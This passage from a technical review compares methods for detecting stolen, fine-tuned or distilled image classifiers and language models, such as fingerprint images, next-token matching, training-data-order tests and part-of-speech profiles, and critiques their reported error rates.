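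The threshold is less convincing. Chen and colleagues calculated a lower limit from the independent models at a 99% confidence level, then multiplied it by 0.9 to get the threshold. On CIFAR-10 the limit is 0.597, less than one standard deviation below the average of either independent group, so a fair number of independent models would probably fall below it. The 99% seems to apply to the average of the independent models rather than to any individual one. The 10% reduction, which the researchers chose by hand, protects individual models from being wrongly flagged by lowering the threshold to roughly four standard deviations below the averages. The researchers also used the same independent models to set and test the threshold.

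### Images far from the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its predicted class changes. Many methods use images close to this boundary, because two independently trained models rarely have exactly the same boundary. A thief can weaken these methods by moving the copy's boundary, for example by training the copy on adversarial examples. *DeepCore* (Sun, Zhang and Li, 2025) instead uses images as far from the boundary as possible.

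They make one such image, called a core point, for each class:

1. Start with an image drawn at random.
2. Calculate the loss −log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the reference model's probability for the chosen class i.
3. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which raises the reference's confidence in class i.
4. Estimate the distance to the decision boundary with DeepFool, a program that searches for the smallest change that would alter the predicted class.
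5. Repeat from step 2 until the distance stops growing.

The examiner then needs only ten queries for a ten-class model. The images look less like photographs as the process continues, because it uses the reference model's weights to add whatever raises that model's score. A model that inherited those weights probably responds to many of the same patterns, and more strongly than an independently trained model does.

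Sun and colleagues tested 80 derived models and 21 independent ones on CIFAR-10. They call the independent models "homologous" because they resemble the reference model in architecture or training data. The table shows how far the suspect models' scores (logits, not probabilities) fell below the reference's, averaged over the ten classes.

| Rounds of optimisation | Independent models | Derived models | Difference |
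|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random image) | 1.9 | 2.2 | −0.3 |
| 100 | 27.4 | 21.4 | 6.0 |
| 200 | 36.3 | 27.1 | 9.1 |
| 300 | 42.3 | 31.0 | 11.3 |

On random images, the scores don't separate derived models from independent ones at all. As the optimisation continues, the gap between the reference's scores and every suspect's grows, but it grows faster for the independent models. Scores also vary much more among the derived models, presumably because these range from lightly edited copies to models trained only on the reference's outputs.

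DeepCore has three rules for deciding from the outputs whether the suspect is a copy. For the L1 rule, the examiner adds up the absolute differences between the two models' logits for the intended class over all the core points. A total below a threshold indicates a copy. For the cosine rule, the examiner calculates the similarity between a model's output vectors for every pair of core points, which gives a table for each model, and then averages the absolute differences between the two tables. A small average again indicates a copy. The clustering rule needs examples of independent models, copies with modified weights, and copies trained on the reference's outputs. The examiner finds the centre of each group and assigns the suspect to the group with the nearest centre.

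There were ten derived models of each of eight kinds. Four kinds reused the reference's weights, through pruning, fine-tuning of the last layer, fine-tuning of every layer, or training on adversarial examples. The other four were trained on the reference's labels or probabilities, with either the same architecture or a different one. The independent models' training data overlapped with the reference's by 0% to 100%. The researchers ran the same comparison on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

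| Rule | CIFAR-10: copies missed | CIFAR-10: honest models accused | CIFAR-100: copies missed | CIFAR-100: honest models accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3% | 0% | 9% | 5% |
| Cosine | 0% | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| Clustering | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |

The paper's claim of zero missed and zero false identifications therefore holds for two of the three rules on the easier dataset. Even there, at 95% confidence, finding no false identifications among 21 independently trained models is compatible with a true rate of up to 13%, and finding no misses among 80 copies is compatible with a rate of up to 3.7%. Sun and colleagues also chose their thresholds to separate the groups well, based on the distances of existing models. If those models included the test models, the results make the method look somewhat better than it is.

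The L1 rule also has a practical problem, because it needs the logits themselves and a service that returns probabilities reveals only the gaps between them. Converting everything to probabilities would lose most of the signal. For one of the ten core points, the reference's logit was 67, the derived models averaged 27 and the independent models averaged 8.5. If the other nine logits were all near zero, these values would give a probability of 0.998 for the independent models and, after any ordinary rounding, 1 for both the reference and the derived models.

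### Images with a probability chosen in advance

*Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Sano, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the owner picks a photograph, a wrong class and a moderate target probability, such as 0.30. A program then adjusts the pixels until the reference model gives the wrong class that probability while still ranking the original class first. If a suspect model also returns about 0.30 for the wrong class, the match is hard to explain unless the two models have the same weights.

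Each step changes the image x to

x − α × sign(β₁∇L₁ + β₂∇L₂),

while keeping every pixel within a small distance of its original value. L₁ and L₂ are the losses for the original class and the chosen class, and ∇ gives the direction in which changing the pixels raises each loss most quickly. The weights β₁ and β₂ balance the two classes. Once the average probability over five steps is within 0.5% of the target, the program halves the step size α so that the value settles. The changes are barely visible, which makes it harder for the service's operator to notice the test.

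The examiner measures the relative error, |target − suspect's probability| / target. A probability of 0.298 would give an error of 0.007, and 0.001 would give 0.997. Sano and colleagues tested several models from the ResNet and VGG families, two common designs of image network, using 100 ImageNet photographs for each model. The average error was close to 0 when the suspect was the reference itself and close to 1 for every other pairing, even though all the models had learned the same 1,000 classes.

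The method also lets the owner convince a sceptic without handing over the model. An outside party can choose the photograph, the class and the probability, ask the owner for a suitable image, and submit it to the suspect service. Because the outside party makes these choices, the owner cannot search for inputs on which the two models happen to agree.

The researchers did not test fine-tuned copies. They expect the method to work on slightly retrained or pruned models, because adversarial changes often transfer between similar networks, but they left testing this for future work. The experiments therefore show only that the method recognises an exact copy. A fine-tuned copy might return 0.12 instead of 0.30, for an error of 0.6, and the examiner could not tell from these results how to interpret that error.

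### Performance on unfamiliar models

A fingerprint is a set of test inputs with their expected outputs. It can work well on the models used to design it but poorly on others. *LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng et al., 2026) tested for this by designing the fingerprint with very few models and then evaluating it on many new ones.

Their method learns each test input together with a small verifier that judges the suspect's response to it. If y is the suspect's output vector and w a list of learned weights, the verifier's score is

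v(y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ wⱼyⱼ)).

Training pushes the score towards 1 for the reference model and its variants and towards 0 for independent models. The examiner averages the scores from 100 such inputs and compares the result with a threshold. In the main experiments, the designers had only the reference model and one independent model to learn from. To add variety without training more models, they also used checkpoints, which are snapshots of the two models saved during training.

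For CIFAR-100, the only independent model used for training was a DenseNet-169. The test set contained 100 independent models from nine architectures, plus the reference model and 90 modified versions of it. LiteGuard's AUC was 0.936. MetaV, an older method that trains one large verifier for all the inputs together, had an AUC of 0.676 when trained on the same two models. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, since a large verifier can more easily memorise the few models it is trained on.

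Training on more models helped substantially. On a different task, predicting the properties of molecules, LiteGuard's AUC rose from 0.803 with one model of each kind to 0.858 with two and 0.944 with five. An owner with enough resources should therefore benefit from training several models the way an honest competitor would. In the leaf dispute, these models should probably differ in architecture and training photographs, not just in their random starting weights.

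Results also depended heavily on how the copy was made. On CIFAR-100, the AUC was 0.996 for fine-tuned copies but 0.786 for distilled ones. At 0.786, if an independent model and a distilled copy were picked at random, the independent model would look more like the reference about one time in five. In an experiment on predicting protein properties, the AUC for distilled copies was 0.534, barely better than guessing.

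### Copies trained on the reference's outputs

Some other methods also have trouble with distilled copies. The table compares results for copies that kept some of the reference model's weights and copies that learned only from its outputs.

| Experiment | Copies that reuse weights | Copies trained on outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, ModelDiff | 108 of 108 found | 0 of 12 found with a different architecture |
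| Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | AUC 1.00 | Two of three extraction methods detected |
| Sun and colleagues, cosine rule, CIFAR-10 | 40 of 40 found | 40 of 40 found |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | AUC 0.955 to 0.996 | AUC 0.786 |

ModelDiff also detected all 24 students that shared their teacher's architecture, but those students were trained using the teacher's internal features, which a thief with only query access can't see.

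Chen and colleagues' results only partly support their argument that a better copy is easier to identify. The divergence fell during two of the three extraction attacks they tracked, and the method that escaped detection produced a CIFAR-10 classifier with only 40% accuracy, compared with 85% for the reference model. But the most accurate stolen model, at 74%, had a divergence of 0.436, while a less accurate one, at 67%, was more similar to the reference, with a divergence of 0.249. A thief might therefore be able to choose a method that produces a model that is both more accurate and harder to identify.

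The method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection* (2025) picks a student's most likely teacher from several candidates. This comparison requires no absolute threshold, but an independently trained model would also have a most likely teacher, so an owner would still need a threshold to make an accusation. The method also requires the student's weights, which a query service doesn't provide.

*CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical limit on both false accusations and missed copies, which few methods do. Before launching the service, the owner adds random noise to the model's embeddings, the internal vectors from which it computes its answers. A thief who trains a copy on the service's answers therefore imitates the noisy model. The examiner estimates the mutual information between the suspect's embeddings and the noisy model's, and declares the suspect a copy if the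 estimate exceeds a threshold τ.

The noise makes the calculation possible. If it has standard deviation σ, and Δ is the largest distance between the reference's embeddings for two neighbouring inputs, the mutual information over n inputs can't exceed

β = nΔ² / (2σ²)

for any model whose embeddings depend on the inputs but not on the noise itself. The threshold lies between 0 and β. For an independent model whose true mutual information is close to zero, the chance of a false accusation is then at most

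exp(−2nτ² / C²), with C = 2(2k + 1) ln n,

where k is the number of neighbouring points that the estimation method considers. A similar formula limits the chance of missing a copy.

These guarantees depend on several conditions:

- The owner must have added the noise before the theft, so the method can't help with a model that is already in use without it.
- The examiner needs the suspect's embeddings, and an ordinary classification service returns only labels or scores.
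- The threshold depends on how many queries the thief made. The examiner has to assume a number, such as 5,000, and the guarantee then covers copies made with at least that many.
- An independent model's expected mutual information must be below the threshold, and a copy's must be above it.

The last condition assumes much of what the examiner wants to prove. Even independently trained models have some mutual information, and the theorem doesn't establish how much to expect when their training data is similar.

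The limits are also loose at realistic sample sizes. Shen and colleagues used 1,000 verification images, and the smallest k they tried was 3, which makes C about 97. One of their stolen models had a mutual information of 2.29. With the threshold set at that value, the formula guarantees only that the false-accusation rate is below 33%, and catching the copy reliably would require a lower threshold, which weakens the guarantee. The true error rate is probably much lower, since the independent models they measured had a mutual information of only about 0.05, but the theorem adds little to this experimental evidence at this sample size.

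On CIFAR-10, CREDIT had an AUC of 1.00 for all four architectures tested and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less. The number of models seems to have been small. The published AUCs for the older methods in the main comparison are all multiples of 1/162, which is what nine copies and nine independent models would produce if ties count as half. All the copies were trained on the service's answers, so the results don't cover a thief who takes the weights and fine-tunes them.

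### From laboratory copies to real theft

Laboratory experiments can prove that a method fails. ModelDiff's 0 out of 12 shows that a thief can escape it by training a different architecture on the reference model's outputs. The experiments also give good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning and pruning leave a clear trace, since several research groups found this with different measures. It is much harder to estimate from them how often a test would be wrong in a real dispute.

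Overall scores depend on the mixture of copies that researchers choose to test. LiteGuard's overall AUC of 0.936 comes from a test set with 15 models for each of six kinds of modification, but real thieves won't use all six equally often. If they all used distillation, the relevant AUC would be 0.786.

Thieves can also try to evade the test. Chen and colleagues simulated a thief who had obtained DeepJudge's test images and fine-tuned a stolen CIFAR-10 model on them. The divergence rose to 0.665, above the average for independent models, while accuracy fell only from 84.8% to 81.4%. New test images restored detection, so owners should keep their images secret and avoid reusing them. Another simulated thief, who didn't have the images, trained the copy on their own adversarial examples. This also defeated the black-box test, but lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. Detection worked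 again after the researchers built new test images from photographs on which the reference was less confident.

The independent models were also artificial, since in most of these experiments they were trained from scratch by the same team that trained the reference model, often with the same code. None of the experiments measured how often a test would wrongly flag a company's model as stolen when the company and the owner had fine-tuned the same public model.

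The same method can do well in one laboratory and badly in another. Three of the papers tested an older technique based on universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns of noise that fool a model on many images. In Sun and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, it missed 6% of copies and wrongly flagged 5% of independently trained models as copies. Yang and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.752 for it on the same dataset. Shen and colleagues, who had to reimplement the technique from its published description, measured an AUC of 0.52 for ResNet models on CIFAR-10, little better than chance. They tested only copies trained on the reference model's outputs, which may explain part of the difference. All three papers were also introducing a competing method, so the researchers had less reason to optimize the older one.

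In tests on models from outside the laboratory, nobody knows which models were derived from others. Li and colleagues searched 20,000 popular Android apps and found 35 models they could compare with MobileNetV2, a public image classifier that many developers reuse. Models with "MobileNet" in their file names tended to group near the public model, as expected if their developers had built on it. But the file names were the only check available, and someone who stole a model would presumably rename the file.

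## Controlled experiments on language models

An examiner can compare the scores of two leaf classifiers class by class, but often can't compare the scores of two language models token by token. Their tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, may differ, so that one keeps "blight" whole while the other splits it into "bl" and "ight". Even if the models share a vocabulary, most of the 100,000 or more probabilities at each position are close to zero, and the suspect service may return none of them.

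The suspect model's text also varies from one query to the next because the service usually draws each token at random. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, found that several methods that compare texts directly became less accurate as the sampling temperature rose. Reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, make the comparison even harder because each random token influences everything after it.

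Access to only part of the confidence vector may not help much. In the same experiments, a method that compares the suspect's logits with the reference's last layer had an AUC of about 0.95 with logits for the full vocabulary, but did little better than guessing with only the top 20. Researchers trying to identify derived language models therefore seldom compare whole confidence vectors, with a KS test or otherwise. They more often count matching answers, or run the suspect's text through their own model and use the probabilities their model assigns to it.

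### How far fine-tuning moves confidence

A copier who fine-tunes a language model changes its confidence scores along with its answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports experiments on six models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned for translation, question answering or mathematics. They computed 12 confidence scores for each combination of model and task, which makes 216 cases, and measured how well each score ranked the model's answers by quality. Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR):

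PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random).

A_score is the area under the curve of the remaining answers' average quality as answers are discarded one by one, starting with the least confident. A_random is the area when answers are discarded at random, and A_perfect is the area when the worst answers are discarded first. A PRR of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means a random one.

After fine-tuning, the PRR was worse in 112 cases (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant). One extra pass through the training data could lower the PRR by as much as 0.290. In one example, a model gave a confidence of 0.39 to the correct answer that lightning can strike the same place twice. After fine-tuning, it gave 0.70 to the opposite answer.

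The PRR results are relevant to comparing a fine-tuned model with the original, even though the PRR doesn't measure how similar they are. The PRR depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if fine-tuning only made the model more confident about everything. Fine-tuning must have changed which answers the model was most confident in, which answers were good, or both. An examiner therefore can't assume that correcting for overall confidence will make a copy's scores match the original's again.

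The researchers also found that confidence depends on how closely an output resembles the fine-tuning data. To detect a fine-tuned copy, an examiner should probably choose prompts unlike that data, where fine-tuning is likely to have changed the scores least. To detect a distilled student, the examiner should probably choose prompts similar to the distillation data, because Huang and colleagues expect the teacher's traits to be strongest there.

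### Matching next tokens

Because fine-tuning can move a model by an unpredictable amount, no fixed level of similarity shows that a suspect is a copy. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, instead compare the suspect's agreement with the reference to its agreement with control models. This is the test that *Witness Overlap* later applied to 176 models. It needs only one token of text per prompt:

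1. Collect a large number of short, unfinished sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". Avoid those with an obvious next word, because almost every model would complete them in the same way.
2. Give every sentence to the suspect, the reference and the controls, and record the first token each model returns. If the service samples at random, repeat the prompt and take the most common token.
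3. Calculate μ, the share of prompts on which the suspect and the reference return the same token, and μᵢ, the same share for the suspect and control i.
4. For each control, test the null hypothesis that μ is no larger than μᵢ.
5. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and compare them with α/m, α/(m − 1) and so on, up to α for the largest. This is the Holm–Bonferroni correction for multiple tests.
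6. Declare the suspect derived only if every p-value is at or below its limit.

The test in step 4 is a z-test, which for T prompts uses

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T),

where p is the average of μ and μᵢ. Suppose the suspect matches the reference on 45% of 1,000 prompts and its closest control on 38%. Then z is 3.2 and the p-value is 0.0007. With 100 prompts and the same percentages, z would be 1.0 and the p-value 0.16.

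The test is stricter than it needs to be for two reasons. The formula treats the two match rates as independent, although they come from the same prompts. The correction is also unnecessary in principle, because an accusation requires the suspect to beat every control, so a lucky result against one isn't enough.

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on popular models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. One benchmark contained ten pre-trained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and 100 models derived from them. The other contained 57 pre-trained models with under 1 billion parameters, 383 derived models and 148 models with no known parent in the set. The researchers used the test to identify the parent from among all the pre-trained models, with the rest serving as controls. Precision is the share of positive results that are correct. Recall, which is the same as power,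 is the share of derived models that the test identifies.

| Prompts | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90% to 95% and recall 80% to 90%. More prompts would not have raised recall much, because the true parent was the most similar model in only 93% of cases in the first benchmark and 89% in the second.

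Precision falls as the number of prompts grows because the p-value, like that of *Holmes*, accounts only for the random choice of inputs. An independent model is nearly always slightly closer to one pre-trained model than to the others, and with enough prompts the test detects this difference.

The choice of controls matters even more. With four controls drawn at random, precision fell to 55% on the larger models and below 10% on the smaller ones. The smaller models included some specialised for medicine and programming, and a general-purpose control is little guide to how often two independent programming models agree.

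In a separate trial, Nikolić and colleagues named a possible parent in advance, as an owner would, and precision rose to almost 100%. But most of the wrong parents they named were chosen at random. A real owner would usually suspect a model because it already resembles their own, so false accusations would probably be more common than in the trial.

Choosing prompts carefully can reduce the number of queries. The researchers drew 64 candidate prompts at a time and kept the one that best separated the models they already had. This cut the average agreement between pre-trained models from 33% to 6%, and 500 such prompts worked about as well as 3,000 ordinary ones. However, each choice depends on earlier ones, so the z-test's guarantee no longer strictly applies.

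### A false accusation between two Pythia models

Kuditipudi and colleagues found a pair of models that the test gets wrong. Pythia-1.4b and Pythia-1.4b-deduped were trained separately, the first on a large text collection called the Pile and the second on a version of the Pile without duplicates, and neither inherited weights from the other. Using prompts from the Pile, Kuditipudi and colleagues compared Pythia-1.4b with Pythia-1.4b-deduped, two fine-tuned versions of Pythia-1.4b, and the ten pre-trained models from Nikolić's benchmark of larger models.

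| Model compared with Pythia-1.4b | Relationship | Matching next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned version, "sft-full" | Derived | 82.1% |
| Pythia-1.4b-deduped | Independent | 79.8% |
| Fine-tuned version, "lamini-docs" | Derived | 77.1% |
| Phi-2, the closest control | Independent | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the least similar control | Independent | 48.8% |

The z-test gives the deduplicated twin a p-value of about 0.00001, so an examiner would declare it derived. Changing the significance level would not solve the problem, because the twin matches Pythia-1.4b more often than one of Pythia-1.4b's real fine-tuned versions does. Any cutoff on the match rate that flagged this fine-tuned version would also flag the twin.

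The prompts may have contributed, since both models had trained on text from the Pile, but they can't be the whole explanation. On Nikolić's ordinary prompts, a smaller pair of Pythia twins agreed 62% of the time, nearly twice the average for two pre-trained models. Kuditipudi and colleagues, who regard versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B as independent, also point out that an older method by Jin and colleagues found version 0.1 more similar to version 0.2 than to any of its own fine-tuned versions.

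Twins like these are an extreme case, because a competitor would rarely use the same architecture and almost the same data. They still show that a tiny p-value from this test can't rule out independent training. The controls came from other developers and were trained on other data, so they didn't show how similar two separate Pythia runs would be.

### Testing for the order of the training data

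Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test, which uses the order of the reference model's training data, separates the same models correctly. Against Pythia-1.4b's training order, the p-value was 7 × 10⁻⁹ for the "lamini-docs" version and 0.96 for the twin.

The examiner ranks n training passages by their position in the training run, and ranks them again by how probable the suspect finds them relative to a comparison model. The Spearman correlation ρ measures how well the two rankings agree. To get a p-value, the examiner converts it to

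t = ρ √((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

and looks up the result in the t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The correlations in the experiments were mostly tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. With 1,000 passages, a correlation of 0.02 gives a p-value of 0.26. With 100,000 passages, it gives about 10⁻¹⁰.

Extra text can create false positives with next-token matching, but it doesn't here, because an independent model isn't systematically correlated with a shuffled order. The examiner doesn't need to assume anything about how an honest rival would have trained its model.

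Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 models that other developers had fine-tuned from Pythia, using 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for each. At a significance level of 0.01, the test linked 26 of them to the right training run. The three it missed each had 1.4 billion parameters and were much worse than their parents at predicting the original training data. The researchers point out that in these cases the copier escapes detection but ends up with a much worse model. That may not deter a copier who wants a specialised model and doesn't mind if it predicts general text less well. One of the three, "fin-pythia", seems to be a finance model.

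The signal can also remain detectable after a great deal of further training. Developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model from OLMo, another family of open research models, on 544 billion more tokens after its first pass through the data. Testing the model against the data order from that first pass still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. The test also found no link between Pythia-2.8b-deduped and the deduplicated data (p = 0.91) but a very strong link to the order of the original data (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰), so the model was probably mislabelled.

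The main obstacle is access. The owner must have kept a record of the training order, and an outside expert can check the result only if the owner discloses at least part of that data. The suspect service must also report the probability its model assigns to a given passage, and many services don't.

If the service returns only text, the examiner can send the first 16 tokens of a passage and check whether the suspect model produces the correct next token. In a trial on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one attempt at each of three million passages gave a p-value of 0.0002, and four attempts at each gave 6 × 10⁻⁷. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that querying GPT-4.1 mini on about 64 million tokens of text would have cost $179 at May 2025 prices. The number of requests is a bigger problem than the cost, because their calculation implies 56 million requests, which the operator could easily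 notice and block.

Sometimes the examiner can't query the suspect model and has only text that it may have generated, such as posts from a social media account. One version of the test counts phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data. On a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, this version required 1.28 million tokens to reach a median p-value of 0.025, far more than most accounts post.

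Another version needs much less text but more computation. The owner repeats the last part of the training run several times with the data in a new order, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the new ones. On very small models, 320 tokens were enough for an approximate p-value below 0.001. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.001, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more. On the small models, the test lost its power once the copier had fine-tuned the model on 1% as many documents as the original training run used.

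### Scoring the suspect's text with the reference model

An owner with no usable training record can still calculate probabilities by running the suspect model's text through the reference model. Mismatched vocabularies don't matter, because the method needs only text from the suspect model. Yang, Liang and colleagues call their version Token-Level Probability Fingerprinting, or TOPF.

The owner sends the suspect 20 prompts and collects one response to each. For every token in a response, the owner then calculates how probable the reference and three control models find it, given the prompt and the tokens before it. For a response y to a prompt x, each model M produces the list

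log P_M(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}), for t from 1 to 1,024.

If the suspect model derives from the reference model, the text it generates should usually be more probable under the reference than under the controls. The probability may also rise and fall along the text in a recognisable pattern.

A small neural network turns the four lists for each response into one vector. The researchers train it on responses from the reference and the controls, so that responses from the same model produce similar vectors. The examiner averages the suspect's 20 vectors to get z and compares it with c_s, the average vector for the reference, and with c_m, the average for each model m in the set. The final score is

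p_s × cos(z, c_s), with p_s = exp(κ cos(z, c_s)) / Σ_m exp(κ cos(z, c_m)),

where the sum covers the reference and the controls, and κ determines how strongly differences in similarity affect the result. A suspect therefore scores highly only if it is close to the reference and closer to it than to the controls.

Yang and colleagues tested six reference models against suspects that included fine-tuned, merged and quantised versions, as well as copies with new system prompts or retrieval. They sampled all responses at a temperature of 0.6.

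| Reference model | AUC | Derived models found at 3% false positives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.946 | 92.6% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.961 | 88.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.987 | 90.2% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.822 | 54.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.000 | 100% | 89.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.985 | 86.7% | 89.6% |

The first three are reasoning models. For Qwen2.5, the scores separated derived from independent models perfectly, yet 11% of the final classifications were wrong because of where the threshold was set. To measure accuracy, the researchers repeatedly split the models at random, set the threshold on 70% of them and tested it on the rest. They placed the threshold halfway between the average scores of the derived and independent models, which works poorly if one group's scores are much more spread out than the other's.

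A simpler score, based only on the probability the reference model assigns to the suspect's text, did almost as well as TOPF on some measures, and for the DeepSeek model its AUC of 0.965 was slightly higher. But at a 3% false positive rate, it found only 72% of the derived models, compared with 93% for TOPF. The controls presumably help with independent models whose text is easy for any model to predict.

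Yang and colleagues also tried an identity test called model equality testing. Its AUC was only about 0.7 for all six references. It was 0.66 for fine-tuned versions of the DeepSeek model and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for a quantised version. These results are unsurprising because an identity test also rejects modified copies.

TOPF's results depended heavily on the type of modification. For the DeepSeek model, the researchers calculated two margins that help explain why. The correlation margin is the correlation between the suspect's token probabilities and the reference's, minus the highest correlation between the suspect's and any control's. The probability margin is the average probability that the reference gives the suspect's tokens, minus the highest average from any control.

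| Suspect | Correlation margin | Probability margin | TOPF's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference itself | 0.421 | 0.126 | – |
| Quantised | 0.410 | 0.108 | 1.000 |
| With retrieval | 0.394 | 0.096 | 1.000 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.363 | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| Merged | 0.113 | −0.033 | 0.114 |
| Independent | 0.087 | −0.045 | – |

Quantisation and retrieval barely changed either margin. Fine-tuning halved the probability margin, but the method still perfectly separated fine-tuned models from independent ones. Merging removed most of the signal, and an AUC of 0.114 means the merged model looked less like the reference than most independent models did.

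These figures come from very few models, though. The DeepSeek set contained five fine-tuned models, one quantised model and one merged model. An AUC of 0.114 is what a single merged model would get if it scored higher than four of 35 independent ones. A merge that kept more of the reference model's weights might be much easier to detect.

### Shared mistakes on multiple-choice questions

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, get around the variability of free text by asking multiple-choice questions. Like Godinot and colleagues' test for classifiers, theirs looks for shared mistakes. The owner uses the reference's logits to choose the questions but needs only a letter from the suspect:

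1. Draw 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions with four options each.
2. Put each question to the reference four times, rotating the options so that every option appears once under each letter.
3. Keep a question if the reference chooses the same wrong option in more than half of the rotations, if that option's average lead over the next best is not negative, and if an unrelated control model chooses it less than half the time.
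4. Rank the remaining questions by the size of the lead, with a penalty if the control often makes the same mistake, and keep the top 40.
5. Ask the suspect these 40 questions in all four rotations. Its score is the share of the 160 answers that repeat the reference's mistake.

Choosing the questions this way makes it much easier to tell the derived model from the unrelated one. On 40 random questions, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent 32 times, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched that parent 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10, and 10 is the number expected from random guessing among four options.

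Zhang and colleagues tested 14 reference models on 770 pairs, 98 of them related. The AUC was 0.967, and at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated pairs, the test found 87.8% of the related ones. In a second experiment, they varied the models' system prompts, sampling settings and retrieval, and the AUC was 0.995. The test doesn't show which model was derived from the other, because the researchers counted two models as related even if the suspect was the reference's parent or sibling.

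They also retested next-token matching on the same 770 pairs and got an AUC of only 0.556. The main reason seems to be the prompt format. Half of the reference models were pre-trained models given bare sentences, while most of the suspects were chat models given the same sentences inside a template that marked them as a user's message. When every model received bare text, the AUC rose to 0.988, above Stemma's 0.965. At a 1% false positive rate, Stemma still found more of the related pairs, 89.8% against 81.6% for the best older method.

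Nikolić and colleagues' test can therefore work very well when the examiner controls the prompt format. Examiners often lack that control with a commercial chat service, which usually adds its own template and system prompt. Using the same template on the reference and control models might help, but the examiner would have to guess what the service adds.

Stemma has a different weakness, because its questions are public. A copier who knew about the method could train the stolen model on the correct answers to MMLU, which would remove the shared mistakes and might even improve the model. Owners could make this harder by writing their own questions and keeping them secret.

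### Finding the teacher of a distilled model

Zhang and colleagues tested some models that had learned from another model's outputs, but counted them as related only to the model whose weights they had inherited. For example, they grouped one Mistral model with Mistral even though it had trained on the outputs of a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. An owner who suspects distillation needs to detect the link to the model that produced the outputs, without any shared weights.

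Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, look for traces of the teacher model in grammar. Their method, SCOUT, replaces each word in a response with its part of speech, so that "the leaf shows rust" becomes determiner, noun, verb, noun. It then counts every sequence of three, four or five labels. It averages these counts for each candidate teacher to form that teacher's profile, ignoring the 15% of patterns that vary least between candidates.

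The distance δᵢ(S, T) between student S and candidate teacher T on prompt i is one minus the cosine similarity between the student's counts and the teacher's profile. Some candidates write in such a typical style that almost any model is close to them, so SCOUT adjusts for this:

Z(S, T) = average over prompts of [δᵢ(S, T) − μᵢ(T)] / σ(T).

Here μᵢ(T) is the average distance between the other candidates and T on the same prompt, and σ(T) is the standard deviation of those distances over all prompts. The candidate with the lowest Z is the most likely teacher. If the second-ranked candidate is almost as close, the method does not identify a teacher.

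Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models descended from two Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Other developers had since trained them further, mostly with reinforcement learning or similar methods. The table shows how many of the 12 each method traced to R1 on two sets of mathematics prompts and two sets of conversation prompts. DistillDetect, an older method, compares the student's token probabilities with those of an earlier version of the student.

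| Method | Mathematics | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |
| Older classifier based on parts of speech | 9 and 9 | 1 and 1 |
| DistillDetect, with the version from before distillation | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |
| DistillDetect, with the version from after distillation | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |

On mathematics, DistillDetect works only if the examiner has the student model from before distillation, which a rival is unlikely to hand over. The older methods' poor results on conversation fit Huang and colleagues' expectation that a teacher's traits fade on unrelated tasks. SCOUT's results suggest that some of those traits remain in the grammar and that the older methods miss them.

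However, the test set was narrow. All 12 models had the same original teacher and descended from only two distilled models, and developers had trained two of the 12 on more of R1's responses. A method that always named R1 would also have scored 12 out of 12. SCOUT correctly did not name R1 for the two Qwen models from before distillation, but two models are far too few to estimate how often its results would lead to a false accusation.

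Even a correct match may not identify the model that the rival queried. Jang and colleagues warn that successive releases of a model, or models linked by distillation, may produce text too similar to tell apart. If a third company distilled the owner's model and the rival trained only on that company's outputs, the rival's model might still resemble the owner's.

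## Theory and measurements for truncated, rounded and rescaled outputs

A commercial service rarely returns a full confidence vector. Its operator may keep only a few entries, round the scores, or rescale them with a temperature so that they match the model's accuracy. These ordinary deployment choices can make an exact copy look different from the reference model, or make two different models look alike.

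### What services return in late 2026

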